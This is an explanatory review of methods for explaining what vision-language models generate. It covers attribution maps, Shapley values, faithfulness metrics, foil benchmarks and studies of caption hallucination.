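# Explaining what multimodal models generate: captions, video summaries and dialogue about images

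## How models turn images and video into text, and what counts as explaining them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text or a score. Such models caption personal photos, read charts, inspect medical scans and answer questions about what a camera captures. Training automatically sets their internal numbers, often billions of them, so a reader cannot tell from a caption alone which part of the picture it is based on, or whether it is based on the picture at all. Research on explaining these models tries to find out. Many of its methods were developed for models that only gave scores or chose among options, but most models in use today generate text.

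### Models that score and models that write

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known scoring model. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second, the text encoder, turns a sentence into another vector. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

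Radford and colleagues started with a model that predicted the words of each caption, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. It took three times as long to learn to recognise object classes as a simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with matching captions to images then improved efficiency another fourfold. Matching is therefore the easier problem, but it doesn't enable CLIP to produce sentences, only to rank those it is given.

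In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) follow the field in calling a model that scores an image-text pair an "encoder" and a model that writes text a "decoder". The names are a little unfortunate, since a decoder also contains an image encoder. A decoder can also take a multiple-choice test. They put two captions into the prompt, labelled A and B, and had the model write the letter of the one that fits the image. An encoder cannot take in both captions at once, so the researcher scores each caption against the image separately and compares the scores. The two kinds of model therefore answer the same benchmark item through quite different computations.

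Three tasks recur in this literature. In captioning, the model describes an image, usually in a sentence. In video summarisation, it condenses a recording to its most important content, either as text or as a shorter video made from selected clips. In image-grounded dialogue, it responds to a series of questions or remarks about a picture, and each reply can depend on the earlier turns as well as the picture. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, distinguish translation, which carries content from one medium into another and tries to preserve it, from summarisation, which discards most of it. Captioning is closer to translation. An explanation of a summary must account for what the model left out as well as what it included.

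### From pixels to a sentence

Most current large models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook by Vo (2026), describes the common form of the encoder, which cuts the picture into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of that size. The encoder's layers then mix information among the patches, and the projector converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words. The prompt, such as "Describe this image", becomes text tokens (words or parts of words), and the language model processes both kinds of token in one sequence.

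Models process video the same way, frame by frame, so the token sequence grows quickly. At 196 tokens per frame, 64 frames produce 12,544 visual tokens.

Each visual token corresponds to a spot in the picture. *ConvCue* (2026), which proposes an addition to the image encoder, notes that a token may also carry context from elsewhere in the image, because the encoder mixes information across positions. Some projectors also merge neighbouring tokens. A high score for the token at the cat's ear therefore does not by itself show that the pixels of the ear mattered.

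The language model generates text autoregressively, one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the sequence so far. The system picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each step is an ordinary classification with the vocabulary as its classes, so any attribution method for classifiers can in principle explain a single step, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) sets out. But the input grows at every step and comes to include the model's own output, which complicates the explanation.

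Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, give an example that will serve throughout. Asked to describe a photograph, a model wrote a caption that begins "A cat is perched on a banana tree". The model splits "perched" into two tokens, "per" and "ched", so these eight words make nine tokens. Write I for the image, q for the prompt and y for the caption, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the caption is a product with one factor for each token:

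$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For the cat this comes to

$$p(\text{A} \mid I, q) \times p(\text{cat} \mid I, q, \text{A}) \times p(\text{is} \mid I, q, \text{A cat}) \times \cdots \times p(\text{tree} \mid I, q, \text{A cat is perched on a banana})$$

The factors differ widely in how much they depend on the image. Thousands of nouns could follow "A", and only the image makes "cat" likely. After "A cat is per", the token "ched" is almost certain even without the image. Every method for explaining generated text has to handle this difference, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they handle it.

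### Four kinds of explanation

People mean several things by "explaining" an output, and the methods differ accordingly.

People use attribution to find out which parts of the input the output depended on. It gives a score to each part, such as an image patch, a region or a word of the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the methods into families. Perturbation methods hide or replace a part and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part. Surrogate methods fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. Shapley methods average a part's contribution over many combinations of other parts. Some researchers also take scores directly from attention weights, which determine how much information from one token the model mixes into another.

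Probing tests what information a model's internal vectors hold. A researcher takes the vectors from some layer and trains a small classifier on them to predict, say, how many cats the picture shows. Success indicates that the vectors held the number, but it doesn't show that the model used it, and a powerful enough classifier may have learned the task by itself. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), describes control tasks, which help to separate a probe that picks up real structure from one that has only memorised its training examples.

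Tracing means following the model's computation to learn how the cat in the photograph leads it to produce the word "cat". Researchers examine particular layers, attention heads or neurons, and often alter one while the model runs to see whether the word's probability changes.

In the last kind of explanation, the model writes reasons for its output, after the answer or before it as step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, the answer to a question about the colour of street paint is "Yellow" and the explanation is "Due to construction". These explanations are the easiest to read. But the model generates them through the same token-by-token process as the answer, so they need explaining too, and nothing in that process forces them to match the computation that produced "Yellow".

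### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The standard terms for that gap are faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility, how convincing it is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates the two. A heat map that highlights the cat's body for the word "cat" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model actually produced the word because of a food bowl in the corner. A faithful map would highlight the bowl, which would look like a mistake.

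Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They extend this argument to tests of whether explanations help users. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model reached any of them. Sun treats this kind of helpfulness as a separate quality, utility, and measures it alongside the other two. That seems right, as long as nobody treats one quality as evidence for another.

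Jacovi and Goldberg also think a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is useless in practice. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a determined critic will find the error. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, judged for particular models, tasks and inputs. Most comparisons of explanation methods for generated text take this form, with one method scoring somewhat better than another.

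### Keeping the response fixed

Most attribution methods need to know how the output changes when part of the input changes. This is easy for a classifier because its classes stay fixed. For a model that writes text, there are two options. The first is to change the image, for example by greying out the cat, and let the model write again. The regenerated response, perhaps "A banana tree with green leaves", shows what the model would do, but it no longer contains the word "cat", so there is nothing to compare with that word in the original caption. The wording can also change when the meaning barely does. "A kitten sits in a banana plant" shares few words with the original caption but describes much the same scene. If the system draws tokens at random, the text can change even when the picture stays the same.

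The alternative is a fixed response, also known as teacher forcing. The researcher feeds the model the altered picture together with the original words, and records the probability of each original token given the original tokens before it. For example, the researcher records how likely "cat" is after "A" now that the cat is grey. Each of the nine tokens gets a new probability to compare with its old one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, already used this method with an older captioning model. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they produced one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". They also produced one for "white", which is not in the caption, because a fixed response need not be something the model wrote.

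Keeping the response fixed is convenient, but it can hide the picture's influence on later words. Once "A cat is perched on a banana" is in place, "tree" stays probable however the picture is altered, so its score can fall very little even if the picture led the model to write "banana" in the first place. Scoring a fixed response measures how well the altered picture still supports the original text, but not what the model would have written instead.

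### Shapley values

Hiding one part at a time gives misleading scores when parts are interchangeable. If the cat's face alone is enough for the model to produce "cat", and so is its tail, then hiding either one leaves the word's probability unchanged, and both score zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles such cases by adding the parts one by one in every possible order and averaging how much each part changes the probability when it is added.

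Let N be the set of n input parts. For any subset S, let v(S) be the model's score for the output when only the parts in S are visible, for instance the probability of "cat" in the fixed response. The Shapley value of part i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding part i to the parts already visible. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i, so the formula averages this gain over what *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) calls "all possible player orderings". The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with nothing visible. A negative value means the part made the output less likely.

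Shapley values depend on what the researcher chooses "not visible" to mean, such as a grey patch, a blurred patch or a deleted token. The number of subsets also doubles with every added part. Parcalabescu and Frank divide most of their images into 36 patches for decoders, which makes about 69 billion subsets even without counting the words in the prompt. As is usual, they sample a small number of subsets, so published Shapley values for these models are estimates.

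### Insertion and deletion scores

To compare attribution methods, researchers need a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on human opinion. The two most common measures come from Petsiuk and colleagues. To compute the deletion score, researchers remove parts of the image, highest-ranked first, and track the probability of the output. If the ranking is good, the probability drops sharply early on, and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, they start from an image without its detail and restore the parts in the same order. A good ranking then makes the probability rise early, so the area is large.

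Here is a made-up case for the word "cat", with the same empty image at the end of deletion and the start of insertion:

| Share of image removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good ranking | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Deletion, poor ranking | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Insertion, good ranking | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

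The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by the step width. For the top row, that is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.275 + 0.125 + 0.075) ≈ 0.28.

In practice, differences between methods tend to be much smaller than this. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues' method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method. They deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value, and inserted them into a blurred copy of the image because shapes pasted onto a blank canvas can themselves look like objects. Half-erased images are unusual inputs for any model, which is one of several weaknesses of these scores.

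For generated text, a score for the fixed response replaces the class probability, and papers compute this score differently. Chen and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens they want to explain. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the geometric mean over the whole response, so a single improbable token lowers the score more. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.60. Yuan and colleagues also run the test in two versions, one that removes only image tokens and one that removes image and prompt tokens from a joint ranking. Scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, even when both are labelled "insertion".

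## Why tests that ask a model to choose do not explain what it writes

The argument for building explanation methods specifically for generated text depends on three claims: early analysis of vision-language models focused on choices, such as whether a caption fits an image; findings about a model's choices do not explain how it writes; and written text has no single score for an explanation to account for. The evidence that choosing and writing differ is strong, but the claim about the missing score needs more qualification than it usually gets.

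### Captions with one thing wrong

A foil is a caption that a researcher has made wrong by changing one word or phrase. Given a photograph of four zebras, a model that can count should prefer "There are four zebras" to "There are six zebras". Shekhar and colleagues built FOIL, an early dataset of foils, in 2017 by altering nouns. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) covers six linguistic phenomena with about 6,800 examples.

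| Phenomenon | Correct caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown. | There are animals shown. |
| Plurality | A small copper vase with some flowers in it. | A small copper vase with exactly one flower in it. |
| Counting | There are four zebras. | There are six zebras. |
| Spatial relations | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table. | A cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table. |
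| Actions | A man shouts at a woman. | A woman shouts at a man. |
| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No. | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? Yes. |

A foil is only useful if a model needs the picture to spot it. In earlier foil datasets, some words appeared mostly in the foils, so a model could do well without using the picture. Parcalabescu and colleagues kept word frequencies about equal in captions and foils. For spatial relations and actions, they used language models to suggest replacements, to avoid implausible foils such as a man standing under a chair. Human annotators then checked every example. One counting test is designed to penalise models that favour small numbers because they are common in the training data. Every correct caption in it has a number of four or more, and every foil has a number from zero to three.

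Most models of the time had been trained to decide whether an image and a text match, so the format suited them and researchers could test them on foils without retraining. VALSE turns even dialogue into a choice by taking its coreference examples from conversations about images and making the caption and foil differ only in the final "yes" or "no".

Probing has a similar limit, because each property needs its own labelled dataset. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes probing studies in which the middle layers best captured interactions between image and text, while the upper layers often emphasised local details or textual biases. Like all probing results, these do not show whether the information ends up in a sentence the model writes.

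The most ambitious toolkit of the period was MultiViz. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, split the explanation of a multimodal model into four stages: how much each part of each input matters, how parts of different inputs interact, what the model's internal features represent, and how those features combine into a prediction. For the interactions they used a neat piece of calculus. Let f be the model's score for a label, x₁ a word and x₂ a part of the image. If the model merely adds up separate contributions from the two, then

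$$f(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = 0$$

A nonzero mixed derivative means that two inputs interact. Taking the derivative with respect to the word "birds", and then with respect to each part of the image, highlighted the birds in the picture.

In a test of the toolkit, people predicted a model's answers to questions about images from the visualisations alone. Those who saw only the importance of each input part were right 55% of the time, and those who saw all four stages were right 81.7% of the time. But every stage starts from a label, and none of the six datasets involves writing a caption. The datasets cover sentiment and emotion, film genres, hospital outcomes, matching captions to images, and two kinds of question answering.

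Research on explaining attention-based models has clearly leaned towards classification. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews work published between January 2020 and January 2024, and lists a primary task for 52 studies. Classification is the most common, with 16. Seven studies come under a broad vision-and-language heading, and none is labelled as captioning. The labels are coarse, so some captioning work may sit under the vision-and-language heading, and the review also covers models that handle only text. Some work on explaining captions already existed, since Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had made maps for single caption words in 2018.

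### The form of the question changes the verdict

Parcalabescu and Frank ran VALSE on four decoders with 7 billion parameters each. BakLLaVA, from October 2023, combines the language model Mistral-7B with the design of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, from January 2024, also builds on Mistral-7B, but takes in images at higher resolution and was trained on better data. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna replaces Mistral-7B with Vicuna, a language model tuned on conversations. mPLUG-Owl3, from August 2024, was trained on long videos as well as images.

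Each model was tested on the examples in two forms. In the easier form, the prompt contained both the caption and the foil, and the model picked one. In the harder form, the prompt contained only one sentence, and the model had to answer whether that sentence matched the image. Guessing scores 50% in both. The averages below are percentages and include the nouns from FOIL.

| Model | Picks caption over foil | Judges one sentence correctly | Accepts correct captions | Rejects foils |
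|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 83 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 85 | 56 | 17 | 94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 79 | 59 | 71 | 47 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 88 | 76 | 77 | 74 |

BakLLaVA rejected every sentence, right or wrong. Someone who saw only its 83% would think it handles most of these phenomena, and someone who saw only its 50% would think it handles none.

Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap to linguistic priors. With both sentences in the prompt, a model can pick the one that sounds more natural and ignore the picture. The hostile counting test supports this explanation for three of the models. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, for example, picked the right caption 73% of the time when the numbers were balanced and 59% when the foils had the small, common numbers. mPLUG-Owl3 showed no such drop.

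A general leaning towards "no" could also explain the gap between the two forms. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to "match" for the correct caption and 20% for the foil. It ranks the two correctly but rejects both, so it scores badly on single sentences. BakLLaVA's results fit this explanation well. *ReCo* (2025), a paper on reducing hallucination, describes an extreme case in which MiniGPT-4, an early open model, mostly fails to give a proper yes or no, and small changes to the scoring script can change its accuracy a great deal. The VALSE scores can't separate a preference for natural-sounding sentences from a preference for one answer, and I expect both contribute.

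Whatever the cause, changing the form of the question changed the result for the same model on the same images. But the experiment compares one kind of choice with another. No model wrote a caption, so the VALSE scores alone can't show that writing differs from choosing.

### The same model, writing

Hallucination is generated content that the image does not support. It allows a direct comparison between what a model writes and what it chooses, because a researcher can check the same object in both. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on the wall of a room that had none. When asked whether there was a clock in the image, the model answered "No".

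They then had the model caption 500 images, asked it about each object it had hallucinated, and deleted the object if it answered "No". The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they asked only about objects they already knew to be absent, so a "No" could only help. A model that answered "No" to everything, as BakLLaVA did on VALSE, would have brought both figures to zero. The figures also imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" for roughly three in five of the objects it had hallucinated.

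Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, ran a fairer version. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about the objects in 500 of its own descriptions, both real and hallucinated. It answered "No" in about 10% of cases, and these tended to be objects that a combination of three object detectors also rated as less likely to be present. So the "No" answers carried information about the picture that the model had not used while writing. Sun and colleagues conclude that yes/no benchmarks may understate how much a model hallucinates in free text. *THRONE* (2024), a benchmark for free-form responses, also found, across a larger set of models, that fewer errors on set questions did not mean fewer errors in free text, and the two were often anti-correlated.

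Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Intervene-All-Paths* that the computation differs too, which matters more for explanation than these differences in behaviour. They blocked all attention from the output tokens to the image tokens while LLaVA-1.5 generated its output. Information from the image could still reach the output through the words of the prompt. On yes/no questions about objects, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. In captions, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 14.6% to 32.4%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 52.2% to 62.4%.

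The likely reason is that in "Is there a dog in the image?", the word "dog" comes after the image tokens, so the model can gather the relevant visual information there before it starts to answer. "Describe this image" doesn't name anything to look for, so the model has to take visual information directly from the image tokens as it writes the caption. A researcher who studied only yes/no questions would conclude that this direct route from image to output hardly matters.

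Qian and colleagues also ranked the model's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how strongly each pushed towards right rather than wrong answers. Rankings from different sets of yes/no questions correlated at 0.82 and 0.84, but rankings from yes/no and multiple-choice questions about the same images correlated at only 0.12. Some of this difference comes from the method, since the ranking measures how strongly each head pushes towards particular answer tokens and the two formats have different answers. Still, the low correlation is a reason for caution about generalising even from one kind of choice to another.

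*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, alongside LLaVA-1.5. It found that the association between image attention and hallucination reverses between yes/no questions and captions, although a common theory holds that models hallucinate when they pay too little attention to the image. One design of hallucination detector still worked for both tasks. It records how each attention head divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output, and compares this with the head's usual pattern on correct tokens. Fitted to labelled examples, the detector averaged 93 on a scale where chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100.

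A model's choices still provide some evidence about its writing. Chen and colleagues rewarded LLaVA-1.5 during training partly for sentences that the model itself, when asked, judged free of hallucination. It then hallucinated less, though the training also used the dataset's own lists of objects. A yes/no answer is decent evidence of what a model can recognise when someone names it, but poor evidence of what made the model write a word unprompted. Most of this work uses LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

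### Is writing just repeated classification?

An attribution method for a classifier explains one number, the score of the chosen class. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which deals with text-only models, notes that methods needing no access to a model's internals typically target models with such well-defined outputs. A caption as a whole has no class, but each step in generating text is itself a classification, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* points out. Parcalabescu and Frank relied on this fact when they computed a separate set of Shapley values for every token that a model wrote.

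The objection can go further. Taking logarithms turns the probability of a whole caption into a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid I, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Shapley values and gradients are linear, so the attribution for a sum is the sum of the attributions. If a researcher explains the log probability of each token in a fixed caption, those explanations add up exactly to an explanation of the whole caption's log probability. That log probability can serve as a single score for the text, but other scores are possible, and they give conflicting results.

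A made-up case shows how. Suppose that only two words of a caption are uncertain, "cat" and "tree". Showing the cat raises the probability of "cat" from 0.5 to 0.9, showing the tree raises the probability of "tree" from 0.1 to 0.4, and neither region affects the other word. The probability of both words together is then 0.05 with both regions hidden, 0.09 with only the cat visible, 0.20 with only the tree visible and 0.36 with both visible. The Shapley values of the two regions depend on the score:

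| Score to explain | Cat region | Tree region |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two word probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability of both words together | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Log probability of both words together | 0.59 | 1.39 |

Adding up the explanations of the two word probabilities makes the cat more important, while explaining the probability of the pair makes the tree more important. A classifier's user rarely has to choose which quantity to explain, because the classifier already outputs a class score. Parcalabescu and Frank chose another option, rescaling the values for each token to a common total and then averaging over tokens. In the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree", the fragment "ched" would therefore count as much as "cat".

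Using logarithms also leaves two problems unsolved. One is that the score measures only the probability of an exact wording. If hiding the cat's whiskers moves probability from "cat" to "kitten", the score for "cat" drops although the meaning has barely changed. A well-posed yes-or-no question avoids this problem because neither answer has an alternative with nearly the same meaning.

The other is that each word depends on earlier ones, so the image gets little credit for "tree" once "banana" is in place. *Attribution Graphs* (a shortened title) raises this problem with methods that score each generated token against the prompt and discard the influence of earlier output. It also objects to plain summing, which treats every token as equally important. Its correction makes no difference when the output is a single token, such as "Yes", "No" or "B", because there is no earlier output to account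 for. Methods built on choices therefore never had to deal with the problem.

Lin and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods for language models extend to multimodal ones "with moderate adjustments", particularly when the method treats visual and textual inputs alike. This conclusion is about moving from text-only models to models that also take images, not about moving from explaining what a model chooses to explaining what it writes. Their examples of causal tracing in generative vision-language models all concern question answering. They also list problems that moderate adjustments have not solved, including how to put visual embeddings into terms that people understand and how to extract the complete circuit behind a task. The survey is good evidence that tools for explaining one token transfer to multimodal models, but it offers little evidence about explaining a paragraph.

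### Which tasks have caught up

Explanation research has advanced furthest on captioning, and the complaint that it ignores captions is now out of date. Kibria and colleagues' list of 52 studies up to January 2024 had no separate label for captioning. Since then, Chen, Guo and colleagues have attributed chosen words of a caption to regions of the image, and Yuan, Wang and colleagues have scored explanations of whole responses. In their hallucination studies, Qian, Wang and their colleagues have examined what happens inside models as they write captions.

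*Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* (Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2025) reviews five tasks in which a model writes about events in a series of images or a video: describing what changed between two images, answering questions about videos, captioning videos, describing films for blind viewers, and telling stories from photographs. The paper notes that researchers have applied interpretability methods to captions and questions about single images, but calls such methods "largely unexplored" for visual events.

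That verdict is too broad for question answering, where two papers trace how a model gets from a video to an answer. *Map the Flow* (2025) blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens in a video model and records the percentage change in the probability of its original answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) blocks attention from language to video, between frames and within frames, each separately.

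Even in late 2026, work on longer text still mostly explains how a model chooses between answers, not how it writes. *From Vision to Language* (2026) traces how information flows from video to text while the model chooses between a caption and a foil, the format FOIL used in 2017. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) looks for the moment and the image region behind a model's judgement about a face in a video. It comes a little closer to explaining free text because it also picks out relevant phrases in the model's written explanation. For appearance and action, though, it explains the gap between the model's highest "Yes" score and its highest "No" score.

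*CircuitProbe* (2025) shows why these methods can't be applied unchanged to summaries. Its analysis of attention flow covers only the first token the model generates, which is enough when the whole answer is "B". But a video summary might begin "The video shows", and its first token would then be the same whatever happened in the video.

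## Explaining a caption word by word

The oldest way to explain a caption is to treat each word as a separate prediction and draw a heat map for it. For "A cat is perched on a banana tree", one map would ideally highlight the cat for the word "cat", and another the tree for "tree". Researchers first took these maps from the model's attention weights, then computed them by sending scores backwards through the network, and more recently have read them from the vectors of the visual tokens. The maps have become much tidier, but the tests used to show this progress mostly compare them with outlines that people drew around objects, so they measure how plausible the maps look to people rather than how faithfully they reflect what the model used.

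### Attention maps

Before the current generation of models, a typical captioner paired an image encoder with an LSTM, a network that keeps a running summary of the words written so far. For each new word, an attention module gave every image region a weight and combined the regions' vectors in proportion to those weights. Displaying the weights over the image as a heat map requires no extra computation, and papers often showed such maps as evidence that the model had found the right object.

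Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, examined what these maps miss. One of their two models used adaptive attention, which mixes image and text into a single vector:

$$c_t = (1-\beta_t)\sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\, I_k + \beta_t\, s_t$$

Here I_k is the vector for region k, α is its attention weight, s summarises the text, and β is the share of the mixture given to the text. The α weights add up to 1 whatever β is. Suppose the previous word, "banana", makes "tree" so likely that β is 0.95. The α weights could still concentrate on the tree, although the image supplies only 5% of the mixture. The LSTM's summary of earlier words also reaches the word predictor directly, without passing through this mixture. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a region made a word less likely.

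Current models have the same problem on a larger scale, with many attention heads in each of dozens of layers. In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) found that after the third layer of LLaVA-1.5, its 576 image tokens together received less than 2% of the answer's attention. The system prompt, which has the least to do with the content, received the most. Yet removing the image tokens from a given layer onwards still affected captions unless the removal began at about layer 30 of 32 or later, so tokens that receive little attention can still have a large influence. For multiple-choice science questions, the removal stopped affecting answers from layer 12, another sign that captions depend on the image differently from multiple-choice answers.

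### Sending relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's raw score for a word and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. Suppose neuron j has relevance R_j and computes z_j as a sum of inputs y_i times weights w_ij, plus a constant. Input i then receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{y_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron has relevance 2, and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to its value of 2, they receive relevance of about 3 and −1. The total stays the same, and the negative share marks evidence against the word.

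Sun and colleagues carried this process back through the word predictor, the attention module and the LSTM to give every pixel and every earlier word a score. For "field" in "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", the scores show how much "grass" contributed as well as which pixels did. The method makes one large simplification by treating the attention weights as fixed numbers. The scores therefore credit a region for what it contributed once the model attended to it, but they don't credit whatever caused the model to attend to it.

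They compared LRP with attention, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM's coarse map with pixel-level gradients. In one test they covered the 20 highest-scoring patches of the image, had the model write a new caption, and counted how often the object word disappeared. LRP and the guided methods removed the word more often than attention did. This test has the usual weakness of regenerated responses. To test the scores given to earlier words, they kept the original caption, deleted the three highest-scoring words from it, and measured the new probability of the word under study. Deleting the words that LRP scored highest lowered this probability most often and by the largest amount.

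They also measured what share of a map's positive scores fell inside the box people had drawn around the object. LRP and Guided Grad-CAM generally did at least as well as attention. Attention did very well in their second model, which had eight attention heads, but they counted only the best head for each word. Someone who doesn't already know where the object is has no way to pick that head.

The most useful thing a word map could do is expose a hallucinated word. Sun and colleagues took 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated object words and tried to separate them using simple statistics of each map, such as its average or its maximum. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is chance. The best statistic was the value that only 5% of pixels fall below:

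| Source of the score | AUC |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.602 |
| The model's own image share, 1 − β | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Attention | 0.560 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.439 |

LRP was no better at detecting hallucinated words than a number the model already computes, and neither is good enough to rely on, partly because hallucinated words have different causes. In several examples the map was mostly negative, which suggests that the word came from the preceding text. In another, the model called a yellow frisbee a banana, and the map correctly showed strong positive evidence on the frisbee. The model had used the image but misread it, so no measure of reliance on the image would catch the error.

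They then used the relevance scores in training. For each content word, they multiplied the word predictor's input features by a factor between 0 and 2, which enlarged those with positive relevance and shrank those with negative relevance. The model predicted the word again from the adjusted features and learned from that prediction for one epoch. They gave control models the same amount of ordinary training. On the smaller dataset, Flickr30K, precision on common object words was higher than in the controls for all eight model variants, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. On the larger COCO dataset, it was higher for five and lower for three. CIDEr, which compares captions with ones people wrote, was lower than in the controls in 12 of the 16 comparisons, though by at most 4.4 points. The gains suggest that the relevance scores carry some information, at least where training data is scarce and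 the model relies on common words. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the idea while the model is writing instead of during training.

### Gradients and optimised masks

Zhang and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to current models under the name LLaVA-CAM. They add up the raw scores of all the tokens in the answer and compute the gradient of that sum with respect to the features at a chosen layer. The gradients give each feature channel k a weight α_k, which shows how strongly the sum responds to it. The heat map combines the channels A_k and keeps only positive values:

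$$\text{Heat} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Bigr)$$

They repeat this on several copies of the image with random noise added and average the maps, which makes them less grainy. In this form LLaVA-CAM gives one map for the whole answer, with the token "ched" counting as much as "cat", but a researcher can start from a single token's score instead. The map also depends on the layer used. Zhang and colleagues found maps that settled on the right region in early layers and scattered in later ones. Computing gradients for long outputs also takes a lot of time and memory. *FastRM* (2024) proposes training a smaller model to imitate gradient-based maps.

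IGOS++ searches for a mask directly. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, extended it from classifiers to free-form answers. Let I be the image, Ĩ a blurred copy, and M a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Their version looks for the mask that minimises

$$f\bigl(I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1-M)\bigr) - f\bigl(I \odot (1-M) + \tilde I \odot M\bigr) + g(M)$$

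where f is the score of the original answer and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Pixels with M near 0 are the important ones. Blurring them should make the score fall (the first term), and showing only them should keep it high (the second term). The last term keeps the important region small and smooth.

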